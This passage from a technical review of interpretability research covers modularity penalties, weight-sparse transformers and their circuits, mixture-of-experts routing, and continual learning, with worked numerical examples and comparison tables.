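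Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks that classified shrunken images of handwritten digits. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and a lower cut means clearer groups.

| Training method | Cut | Cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
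| Eigenvalue penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the cut, but the unpruned networks were on average less clustered than copies with shuffled weights. Much of the apparent clustering therefore came from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement also contributed, but accuracy was almost four percentage points lower than in pruned networks without the penalty.

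Their other method sets the groups in advance and acts only before training. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the starting weights by 4.6 between neurons with the same tag and by 0.6 between neurons with different tags. About one weight in ten connects neurons with the same tag, so the average weight size stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). In fully connected networks, this increased clustering without reducing test accuracy. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks.

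Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, fixed the groups and penalised the links between them throughout training. They reported that the resulting clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the classes in CIFAR-10. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) also found smaller circuits in a larger study, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, but the clusters were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks.

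Both studies divide a layer's input and output neurons into matching clusters. The 2025 study measures their separation as:

C = sum of squared weights within clusters / sum of all squared weights

Training rewards both a high C and good performance. Most experiments used four clusters of equal size. Golechha and colleagues chose the clusters arbitrarily because a more careful choice gave no lasting benefit. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a C of about 0.6 when an algorithm searched for the best two clusters, compared with 0.5 for two random clusters.

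C can make weak links look less important than they are. In the example with four neurons, 10% of each group's link weight leads out of it, but C is (0.9² + 0.9²) / (0.9² + 0.9² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99. Béna and Goodman's experiments showed that even a few connections between modules can prevent specialisation, so a C close to 1 does not guarantee that the clusters work separately.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether a cluster was sufficient for recognising a class by switching off all the others, and whether it was necessary by switching off only that cluster. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, the clusters of an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, so this result alone does not show that clustering caused the specialisation.

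In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster typically could not produce the right answer alone, whether or not training had encouraged clusters. In a version of Gemma trained on chemistry problems, clusters hardly specialised by problem type in either case, and the ordinary model performed better than the one trained to form clusters.

The comparison with ordinary networks is essential because any two groups of neurons will differ somewhat in which classes they affect, as Rossigneux and Haroun's ablations showed. A penalty on links also does not push the network to process trucks in one cluster and ships in another. Four clusters can stay almost separate while each computes part of the evidence for every class, much like the three modules that together solved the addition task.

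### Noise that favours separate pathways

A network can also become modular when its neurons are unreliable. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A network can do this with four separate pathways, or it can mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later. Ordinary training usually finds a mixed solution, because far more mixed solutions exist.

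They added random noise to every hidden neuron during training, with a variance that depended on the neuron's activation h:

noise variance = σ² × |h|^α

If α is 0, every neuron is equally noisy. If α is 1 or 2, more active neurons are noisier, as in the brain. Separate pathways emerged when α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0.

This is because noise disturbs the cancellation that mixed solutions rely on. If an output should equal an input of 1, a direct pathway needs one neuron with activation 1. A mixed pathway might use one neuron with activation 4, which adds an irrelevant input of 3 to the 1, and another with activation 3, which the output subtracts. With α = 2, the variance of the output's noise is σ² × 1² = σ² for the direct pathway and σ² × (4² + 3²) = 25σ² for the mixed one.

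Qian and colleagues turned this effect into a penalty that needs no actual noise. For α = 2, it adds up the following quantity over all links:

w² × h²

Here w is a link's weight and h is the activation of the sending neuron. The penalty produced the same kind of modules as the noise. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not, because it does not depend on the activations.

Not every mixture increases the penalty, though. In the earlier example, two neurons carried (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Their squared activations add up to a² + b², the same as if each neuron had carried one signal. The penalty therefore does not favour separate neurons in a linear network, and Qian and colleagues found no modules in one trained with α = 2. With neurons whose response bends at zero, the penalties were no longer equal, while functions that level off, such as tanh, produced much weaker modules.

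Dropout also led to modular wiring in these experiments. Silencing a neuron with probability p is equivalent to adding noise of average squared size p × h², so it acts like noise with α = 2. This may help explain why Filan and colleagues found the clearest clusters in digit networks trained with dropout.

The main obstacle is the amount of data. Qian and colleagues varied the number of independent functions, D, and found that the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with D. To learn that the first output ignores the second input, a network has to see what happens when that input changes and the others stay nearly the same. It therefore needs examples that lie close together in all D dimensions. Their estimate is:

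examples needed ≈ β × D × mᴰ

Here m is the number of small intervals into which each input's range must be divided, and β allows for errors in the estimate. If m is 5, the last factor is 25 for two functions, 625 for four and 390,625 for eight. A designer who already knew which input belonged to which output could build separate pathways and would need only about as much data as for a single function.

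Qian and colleagues report the largest benefits from such built-in pathways. When a network's first layers kept two inputs separate by design, it could learn a bell-shaped function from two opposite quadrants of the input space and usually predict the other two correctly. Fully connected networks could not do this. These tests show that modules can help a network generalise, but the penalty did not create these modules.

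In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) penalised the mutual information between groups of neurons rather than their connections. They trained recurrent networks to hold two bits in memory or to separate two mixed signals. The groups developed clearly different patterns of activity but only moderately separate wiring, and the difference in activity appeared first. They conclude that function probably shapes structure during training. If so, a penalty on connections acts on something that normally follows specialisation.

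### Why modular wiring may not prevent forgetting

Qian and colleagues expect modular networks to forget less, but they tested noise resistance and generalisation instead. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Soligo and colleagues tested forgetting. The claim that these penalties reduce forgetting in networks trained by gradient descent is therefore still a prediction.

The prediction is reasonable in some cases. If one module handles the first output and another handles the second, training only on the second output sends no gradient from the prediction error into the first module. But the modules in these experiments formed while the network was learning all the functions together. In continual learning, the first modules form before the data for a later task are available, so nothing in training favours leaving a separate module free for that task. If the new task uses the same outputs as the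 old one, its gradients can also enter the old modules.

A penalty on the size of weights can cause forgetting if it stays on during later training. It pushes every weight towards zero, and only the training data keep useful weights from shrinking. Once the old task's data are gone, nothing counteracts the penalty on weights that only that task needs. Liu and colleagues trained their formula networks for 20,000 steps with a step size of 0.001, using Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. With these settings, a steady push from the penalty alone would shrink a weight of 1 to zero in roughly 1,000 steps. Switching the penalty off after the first task would prevent this, but it would also remove the pressure for later tasks to form modules.

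The noise-based penalty avoids part of this problem. It multiplies each weight by the activation of the sending neuron, so it does not penalise an inactive neuron's outgoing weights. An old module would be safe from the penalty as long as new inputs did not activate it.

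## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Connection penalties simplify a network's wiring by gradually shrinking its weights. A more drastic method is to allow only a small, fixed number of nonzero weights. Researchers have done this by pruning trained networks and, more recently, by enforcing the limit throughout training.

### Pruning did not make neurons clearer

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning makes individual neurons easier to interpret. They took a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the others to their values from early in training and retrained the network. They repeated this cycle many times. The pruning removed connections but kept every feature map.

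They compared each feature map with images in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, objects and scenes. A map counted as interpretable if its strongly active region and one concept had an overlap above 0.05, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This standard is lenient. If a map is strongly active on 100 pixels, a dog covers 200 and they share 20, the overlap is 20 / 280 ≈ 0.07, so the map counts as a dog detector even though 80% of its strongly active pixels lie outside the dog.

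After 83% of the weights were pruned, about as many of the 2,048 feature maps in the last group of layers were interpretable as before. Pruning more weights reduced both interpretability and accuracy.

### Enforcing the limit during training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their models are *transformers*, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and the entries in this list are called *residual channels*. Every layer takes its input from these channels and adds its output to them.

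There are two kinds of layers. *MLP layers* contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately. *Attention layers* move information between tokens, using components called heads. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies to the current token.

Gao and colleagues changed the training as follows:

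1. Start with a dense network, in which all weights can be nonzero, and take an ordinary training step.
2. In every weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two weights, for example, (0.9, −0.6, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.9, −0.6, 0, 0).
3. Repeat this after every step. The share of weights kept falls steadily during the first half of training and then stays at its target.

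In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if a single step makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer.

A network with so few connections can hardly spread one feature over many channels. Gao and colleagues could also widen the network without adding nonzero weights, making more neurons available for features. Frankle and Bau's pruned networks had no extra neurons and kept a far larger share of their weights, which may help explain the different outcomes. The two studies also measured different things, since Frankle and Bau examined single feature maps and Gao and colleagues mainly measured circuit size.

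### Finding the circuits

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose an operation based on whether a variable holds text or a set of items.

A circuit consists of *nodes* joined by *edges*. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, gradient steps adjust a mask that switches nodes on or off, to minimise the task's loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability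 of about 86% for the right answer.

The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss than those in a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. Part of this difference comes from measuring size mainly by the number of edges. Ten nodes that all feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model, but most of those edges cannot exist in a sparse one.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, avoided this problem by counting nodes instead of edges. He trained two-layer models on simple English stories and searched for circuits for three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage therefore does not depend entirely on counting edges, but it varies between tasks.

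### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose that the model has received the Python code `print("hello` and has to close the quotation:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. It detects that a quotation has started. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign gives the type.
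2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is positive and nearly constant, so the head copies information mainly from the opening mark.
3. The copied value is positive here, which raises the probability of a double closing mark. A negative value would favour a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have only 41 edges in total, including those the circuit does not use. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could trace such a circuit without first choosing a task. Some of its nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not.

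### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Another circuit decides whether to end a row of a Python list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It works in three steps:

1. The model's internal code for an opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far and stores the result as the list's depth.
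3. Another head compares this depth with a threshold. If the depth is high enough, it raises the probability of two closing brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two opening brackets among 20 tokens also give 0.1, and the nested list now looks flat. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

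Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists. The complete sparse model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. This is strong evidence of understanding, because they correctly predicted behaviour that they had not used to find the circuit.

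Such explanations still take considerable work. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and related parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

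### Sufficient and necessary circuits

Gao and colleagues used *mean ablation*, which fixes a node at its average activation, to show that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. The model could still do a task when they ablated every node outside its circuit, but performance fell sharply when they ablated only the circuit.

Replacing a node's activation with its average removes the node's information about the current input but keeps any constant contribution that other nodes depend on. For example, if a node's activation is always close to 5, setting it to zero could disrupt later layers even though the node carries almost no information.

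Mean ablation does not show that the model normally computes its answer the way the circuit does. If the nodes outside a circuit are irrelevant, replacing their activations with those from randomly chosen inputs should not hurt performance either. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation. The search can also find a circuit that works only because the rest of the model is held constant, much as a learned mask can find a subnetwork that can perform a function but does not normally do so.

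Drori found several examples of this problem. In one, he took a task where the model predicts "he" or "she" after a name and changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this meaningless task right more than 95% of the time, while the original task needed about 10 nodes. In other examples, nodes had different meanings in the extracted circuit than in the full model.

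Another test used sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman. In these sentences, choosing the pronoun of the gender opposite to the second name also gives the right answer. The search reached the target loss in 77 of 100 runs. Many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it cannot have relied on the shortcut.

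Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but he acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. He also found that the searches exploited the model's last normalisation step, which magnified the weak signals left after ablation. When he fixed the normalisation scale, the circuits became much larger. His results count against the search for circuits, not against training with sparse weights. They matter less for the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues confirmed its predictions on the complete model.

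### Describing single weights

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could identify all the text on which a weight matters. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those tokens to a language model, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

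To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. *Recovery* is the share of the lost performance that this restores:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

*Inverse* is calculated like recovery, but with the weight restored only where the description does not apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

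Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. Restoring the weight where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and 1 minus inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A description that always applied would score a perfect 1 without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected any that applied to more than half of the tokens.

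They then tested the best description for each weight on new text. The "robust" column below counts a weight only if its average score over ten further samples was reliably high. The percentages are of sampled nonzero MLP weights.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
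| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the order of the four models. The finding that sparse models have more describable weights is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

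Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no robust description. Some had such small effects that random variation overwhelmed the measurement, but this is only part of the explanation, because only about a quarter of the weights with large effects had a robust description. The descriptions were also limited to simple rules about tokens, which could not express that a phrase refers to a person, for instance, and could not easily track whether a quotation was still open. Other weights may serve several unrelated functions, but the study cannot show how many.

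Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count weights at zero as interpretable, which lets them conclude that most of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, this would be true even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. A successful description shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. Such descriptions can still add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded mostly to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate descriptions, several of which depended on how many digits the number had.

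### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Modern AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, the dense multiplication units on Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also computes an update for every weight, including those that immediately return to zero.

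For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

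Limiting the number of active neurons, instead of the number of nonzero weights, may also make neurons easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active for a token. Descriptions of its neurons predicted with 86.6% accuracy when they would be active, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

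### Explaining models that already exist

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to study an ordinary dense model. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, small networks that translate activations between the two models before each layer. The training aimed to make the translations accurate and to reproduce the dense model's predictions when a calculation started in one model and finished in the other.

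To test the link between the two models, the researchers found the node in the sparse model's circuit that represents the type of quotation mark. They computed the change that would turn its activation for a double mark into its activation for a single one, and used a bridge to translate this into a change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two examples, with nodes chosen by hand, show that the translated change can influence the dense model, but not that both models use the same circuit.

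In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W of an existing model by a product AB of two matrices with many zeros, which avoids training a new model from scratch. Each intermediate unit between A and B connects to only some input and output channels, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with sparse weights and the same number of nonzero weights. It used less than 1% as much training text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. But the comparison model had only about 68% of its weights at zero, a far smaller share than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the comparison does not show that the method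 can produce circuits as simple as theirs.

Sparse retraining may also be unnecessary for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features. Their comparison with autoencoders does not show whether these circuits are as simple as those in weight-sparse models.

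### Forgetting remains untested

Nobody appears to have tested weight-sparse language models for forgetting. Small circuits might help, because two tasks that each use few nodes could overlap less. But the training method has no rule that protects an old circuit, and two of its features could damage such a circuit.

Old and new tasks compete for a limited number of nonzero weights. If training on a new task makes a zero weight nonzero, another weight in the same matrix must be set to zero, and that weight may belong to an old circuit. The optimiser that Gao and colleagues used also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it could erode an old circuit, as a penalty on weight size can. The method would then zero any weight that became too small.

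A researcher who had identified a circuit could freeze its weights before training on a new task, as PackNet does with a task's weights. Freezing the nine edges of the quotation circuit would use almost none of the model's capacity. But it might not preserve the circuit's behaviour, because later training could change what other parts of the model write to the channels the circuit reads.

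## Sending inputs to different expert subnetworks

*Mixture-of-experts* models leave out whole blocks of weights, so they avoid the scattered zeros that make weight-sparse models slow. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks a few of several parallel experts for each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such models may use only 2–15% of their weights on each input. The borders between experts are fixed in advance, and anyone can record which experts a token activates, but neither fact shows what the experts specialise in.

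### One token through four experts

In a transformer, the experts usually replace a layer's single MLP, and each expert is a smaller MLP. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a weight matrix, which gives a score hᵢ for each expert i.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities: gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).
3. It selects the k experts with the highest probabilities.
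4. The layer runs only these experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability: y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x).

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so with k = 2 the layer runs experts 1 and 2. If their outputs for one channel are 3 and 1, the layer's output for that channel is 0.64 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 = 2.16. The layer does not run experts 3 and 4, and this token's prediction error does not change their weights.

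Without a safeguard, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a *load-balancing* term to the loss:

balance loss = α × M × Σ fₘ × Pₘ

Here M is the number of experts, fₘ is the share of tokens that expert m receives, Pₘ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the term. If four experts share the tokens equally, the loss is α × 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = α. If one of them receives every token with a probability of 1, the loss is 4α.

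The load-balancing term can work against specialisation. Suppose that a layer has four experts, that expert 1 specialises in medicine, and that a batch contains only medical text. The term equals 4α if the whole batch goes to expert 1, but only α if the batch is spread evenly over all four experts. If the next batch contains only computer code, the term is again lower when the code is spread over all four. Each expert may then end up with some of the medicine and some of the code.

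The strength of this effect depends on how many topics each batch covers. The language model OLMoE-1B-7B trained on batches of about four million tokens, which would normally cover many topics. Experts with separate topics could share such a batch evenly, so the argument is weaker for this model unless the developers balance smaller portions of each batch.

### Branches that divide features without a router

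Parallel parts of a network can specialise even when every part processes every input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had two separate branches in its first two layers so that it could train on two chips. One branch developed mostly black-and-white detectors for edges and stripes, and the other mostly colour detectors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found the same division after retraining AlexNet, in other networks with split early layers, and after training on a different collection of photographs.

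They also found this specialisation in deeper layers of another classifier, InceptionV1. In one layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons. If features were scattered at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. That branch uses larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit curves. But the corresponding branch in the previous layer has filters of the same size and specialises in colour, so filter size cannot be the whole explanation.

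Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the division. Once the early part of a branch contains some curve detectors, its later part can combine them into more complex curve features, which makes additional curve detectors in the early part more useful. Branches may also reveal a division that already exists in networks without them. In InceptionV1's first two layers, which have no branches, the main pattern in the sizes of the weights separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones.

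These branches split up the features of each input, rather than sending different inputs to different subnetworks as a router does. Processing a photograph of a zebra requires both edges and colours, so every branch contributes. The evidence also includes no ablations of the branches.

### What experts in language models respond to

Researchers have mostly failed to find experts that each handle one subject, such as medicine or code. Lasy and colleagues followed about ten million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code, through gpt-oss-20b. In a few experts, one source was heavily overrepresented, but most received a mix of sources close to that of the whole collection.

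Lasy and colleagues propose that experts have *superposed specialisation*, meaning that each handles a collection of narrow, unrelated topics. They describe one expert that is active for both instructions to a C compiler and names of herbs and spices. They offer two explanations. One is load balancing, and the other is that topics which rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as features can share neurons in superposition.

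Their method, RouterInterp, describes an expert in four steps:

1. Compute the expert's *routing margin*, which is its score minus the score it has to beat to be among the top k. In the example above, expert 1 has a score of 2 and has to beat expert 3's score of 0, so its margin is 2.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the model's activations, and estimate how much each feature adds to the margin. Keep the 45 features that favour this expert most strongly, assigning no feature to more than one expert.
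3. For each feature, collect passages in which the feature is active and the token goes to this expert, and others in which the feature is active but the token goes elsewhere.
4. Give both sets to a language model, which writes a single description of when the router selects the expert.

To test a description, a second language model used it to judge 100 new passages, of which 15 contained tokens that had gone to the expert. The score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right (precision) with the share of true cases found (recall):

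F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. The table gives averages over experts and layers.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of tokens that the expert most often receives | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Description based on passages where the expert's output is strongest | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.492 | 0.602 |

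RouterInterp did better than the alternatives in every layer tested, but its descriptions are still rough. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the "yes" answers were wrong. The second language model seems to be a fair judge, since it agreed with human raters on 86% of 150 examples, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. Herbst and colleagues, who developed the method in the table's middle row, had reported F1 above 0.8 for most experts. Half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. The positive passages were also the ones that activated the expert most strongly.

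To test for superposed specialisation, Lasy and colleagues sorted feature descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. They argue that the features of an expert with a single coherent topic should fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6.

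That last figure is too strict, because gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of its 32 experts for each token. If there were 50 equally common clusters and all tokens in a cluster went to the same four experts, each expert would still receive tokens from about 6 clusters on average (50 × 4 / 32). OLMoE selects 8 of 64, which gives the same number. The measured values therefore show that experts cover varied material, but these values are about midway between what this fixed assignment would give and what random assignment would give.

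An expert that responds to unrelated topics can still contain neurons that each respond to one concept. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could detect a concept from the activations of only a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers using a single neuron often did nearly as well as those using many, but in dense models they did poorly. One expert could therefore have a neuron for herbs and another for compiler instructions, and the topic would be much easier to infer from which of its neurons are active than from which expert is active. However, the classifier results are only correlational.

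Researchers have used ablation to find experts that matter for particular behaviours. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which removing a small set of experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off, and another study that removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code. These results show that some experts are necessary for a behaviour or unnecessary for a task, but not that those experts do nothing else.

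### Monet's 262,144 experts

If experts each handle several topics because there are more topics than experts, adding experts should make each one more specialised. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so they built each expert from two parts.

In the simpler version, a layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves. Expert (i, j) combines bottom half i with top half j:

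Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ × σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here U and V are weight matrices, b and c are biases, and σ is the activation function. The 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves form 262,144 combinations. The router scores the bottom and top halves separately and multiplies the two results. For example, if bottom half 32 has a probability of 0.5 and top half 49 has a probability of 0.4, expert (32, 49) gets a weight of 0.2. A second version splits each expert into left and right halves instead.

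Two extra losses shape the routing. One encourages the router to use all the halves equally. The other is 1 minus the router's highest probability, which encourages confident choices. Rossigneux and Haroun's entropy terms had the same two aims.

Monet performed slightly worse than ordinary models. The left–right version, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a Llama-style model of 3.8 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text. The bottom–top version averaged 50.3%. The drop was much larger when Park and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, which lowered its average from 57.1% to 47.3%.

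Park and colleagues report that they could remove knowledge of particular subjects or languages by switching off groups of experts, without harming general performance. Evidence that single experts are monosemantic comes largely from examples, some of which are ambiguous. An expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" was strongly active for SO₂ and CCl₄, but also for "Formula F2", the name of a recipe in a nutrition text. The expert may respond more generally to letters in formula-like names.

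Monet's experts are also not fully separate. Each shares its bottom half with 511 others and its top half with another 511, so training one expert changes parts of 1,022 others. Monet's design alone therefore does not prevent new training from changing old experts.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) also makes routing clearer by using a very large number of experts. According to Lasy and colleagues, the method needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of compute. Another approach reserves experts for chosen data by controlling which weights each kind of data may update.

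### How a router can cause forgetting when the experts are frozen

A developer could try to prevent forgetting by adding an expert for each new task and freezing the old ones. The old experts would keep their abilities, but the router might stop using them. In the earlier example, a token had scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the layer ran experts 1 and 2. If training on a new task changes the router so that the same token has scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and −1, the layer runs experts 3 and 2. This *router drift* changes the layer's output even though the experts are unchanged.

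Adding an expert can have the same effect even if the router's weights for the old experts stay fixed. If a fifth expert scores 3 for the token, it replaces expert 2, and expert 1's probability falls from 0.64 to 0.23. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) identifies this as a cause of forgetting in growing networks, because the new expert never trained on the old classes.

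Training a router on the new task alone makes the problem worse, because the router can reduce its loss by sending every input to the new expert. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) therefore combines replay with frozen experts, which later training cannot change. Its system recognises people's activities from changes in radio signals and has one expert for each place. After training a new expert, it retrains the router on the new data mixed with a small sample from every earlier place, so that the router keeps sending inputs from those places to the right experts.

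### Modules that score their own relevance

A network can also do without a shared router. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, give each module a second component that estimates whether an input resembles the data on which the module trained. In most layers, this component tries to reconstruct the module's input from its output. It usually does so well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. The layer then weights the modules by their reconstruction errors:

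wₘ = exp(−errorₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−errorⱼ)

If two modules have errors of 0.5 and 2.5, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the modules' outputs.

During training, the network adds a module to a layer when every existing module in that layer scores the input as unusual, judged by how many standard deviations each module's score lies from its usual value. The new module first trains to produce outputs that the modules above it score as familiar, which makes it compatible with them and encourages the network to reuse them. The network can add more modules only after this phase. It freezes the existing modules when the task changes.

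Ostapenko and colleagues tested the method on sequences of six image-classification tasks in which the last task was a variant of the first. The network received the task identity during training. The table gives average accuracy over six runs.

| Method | Task identity at test time | Last task has less data | Last task has more data | Last task has altered images | Last task has altered labels |
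|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | Given | 62.7% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Local module composition | Given | 66.6% | 60.1% | 69.5% | 66.7% |
| Local module composition | Withheld | 67.2% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 55.1% |
| Replay | Withheld | 60.4% | 65.3% | 58.8% | 47.6% |

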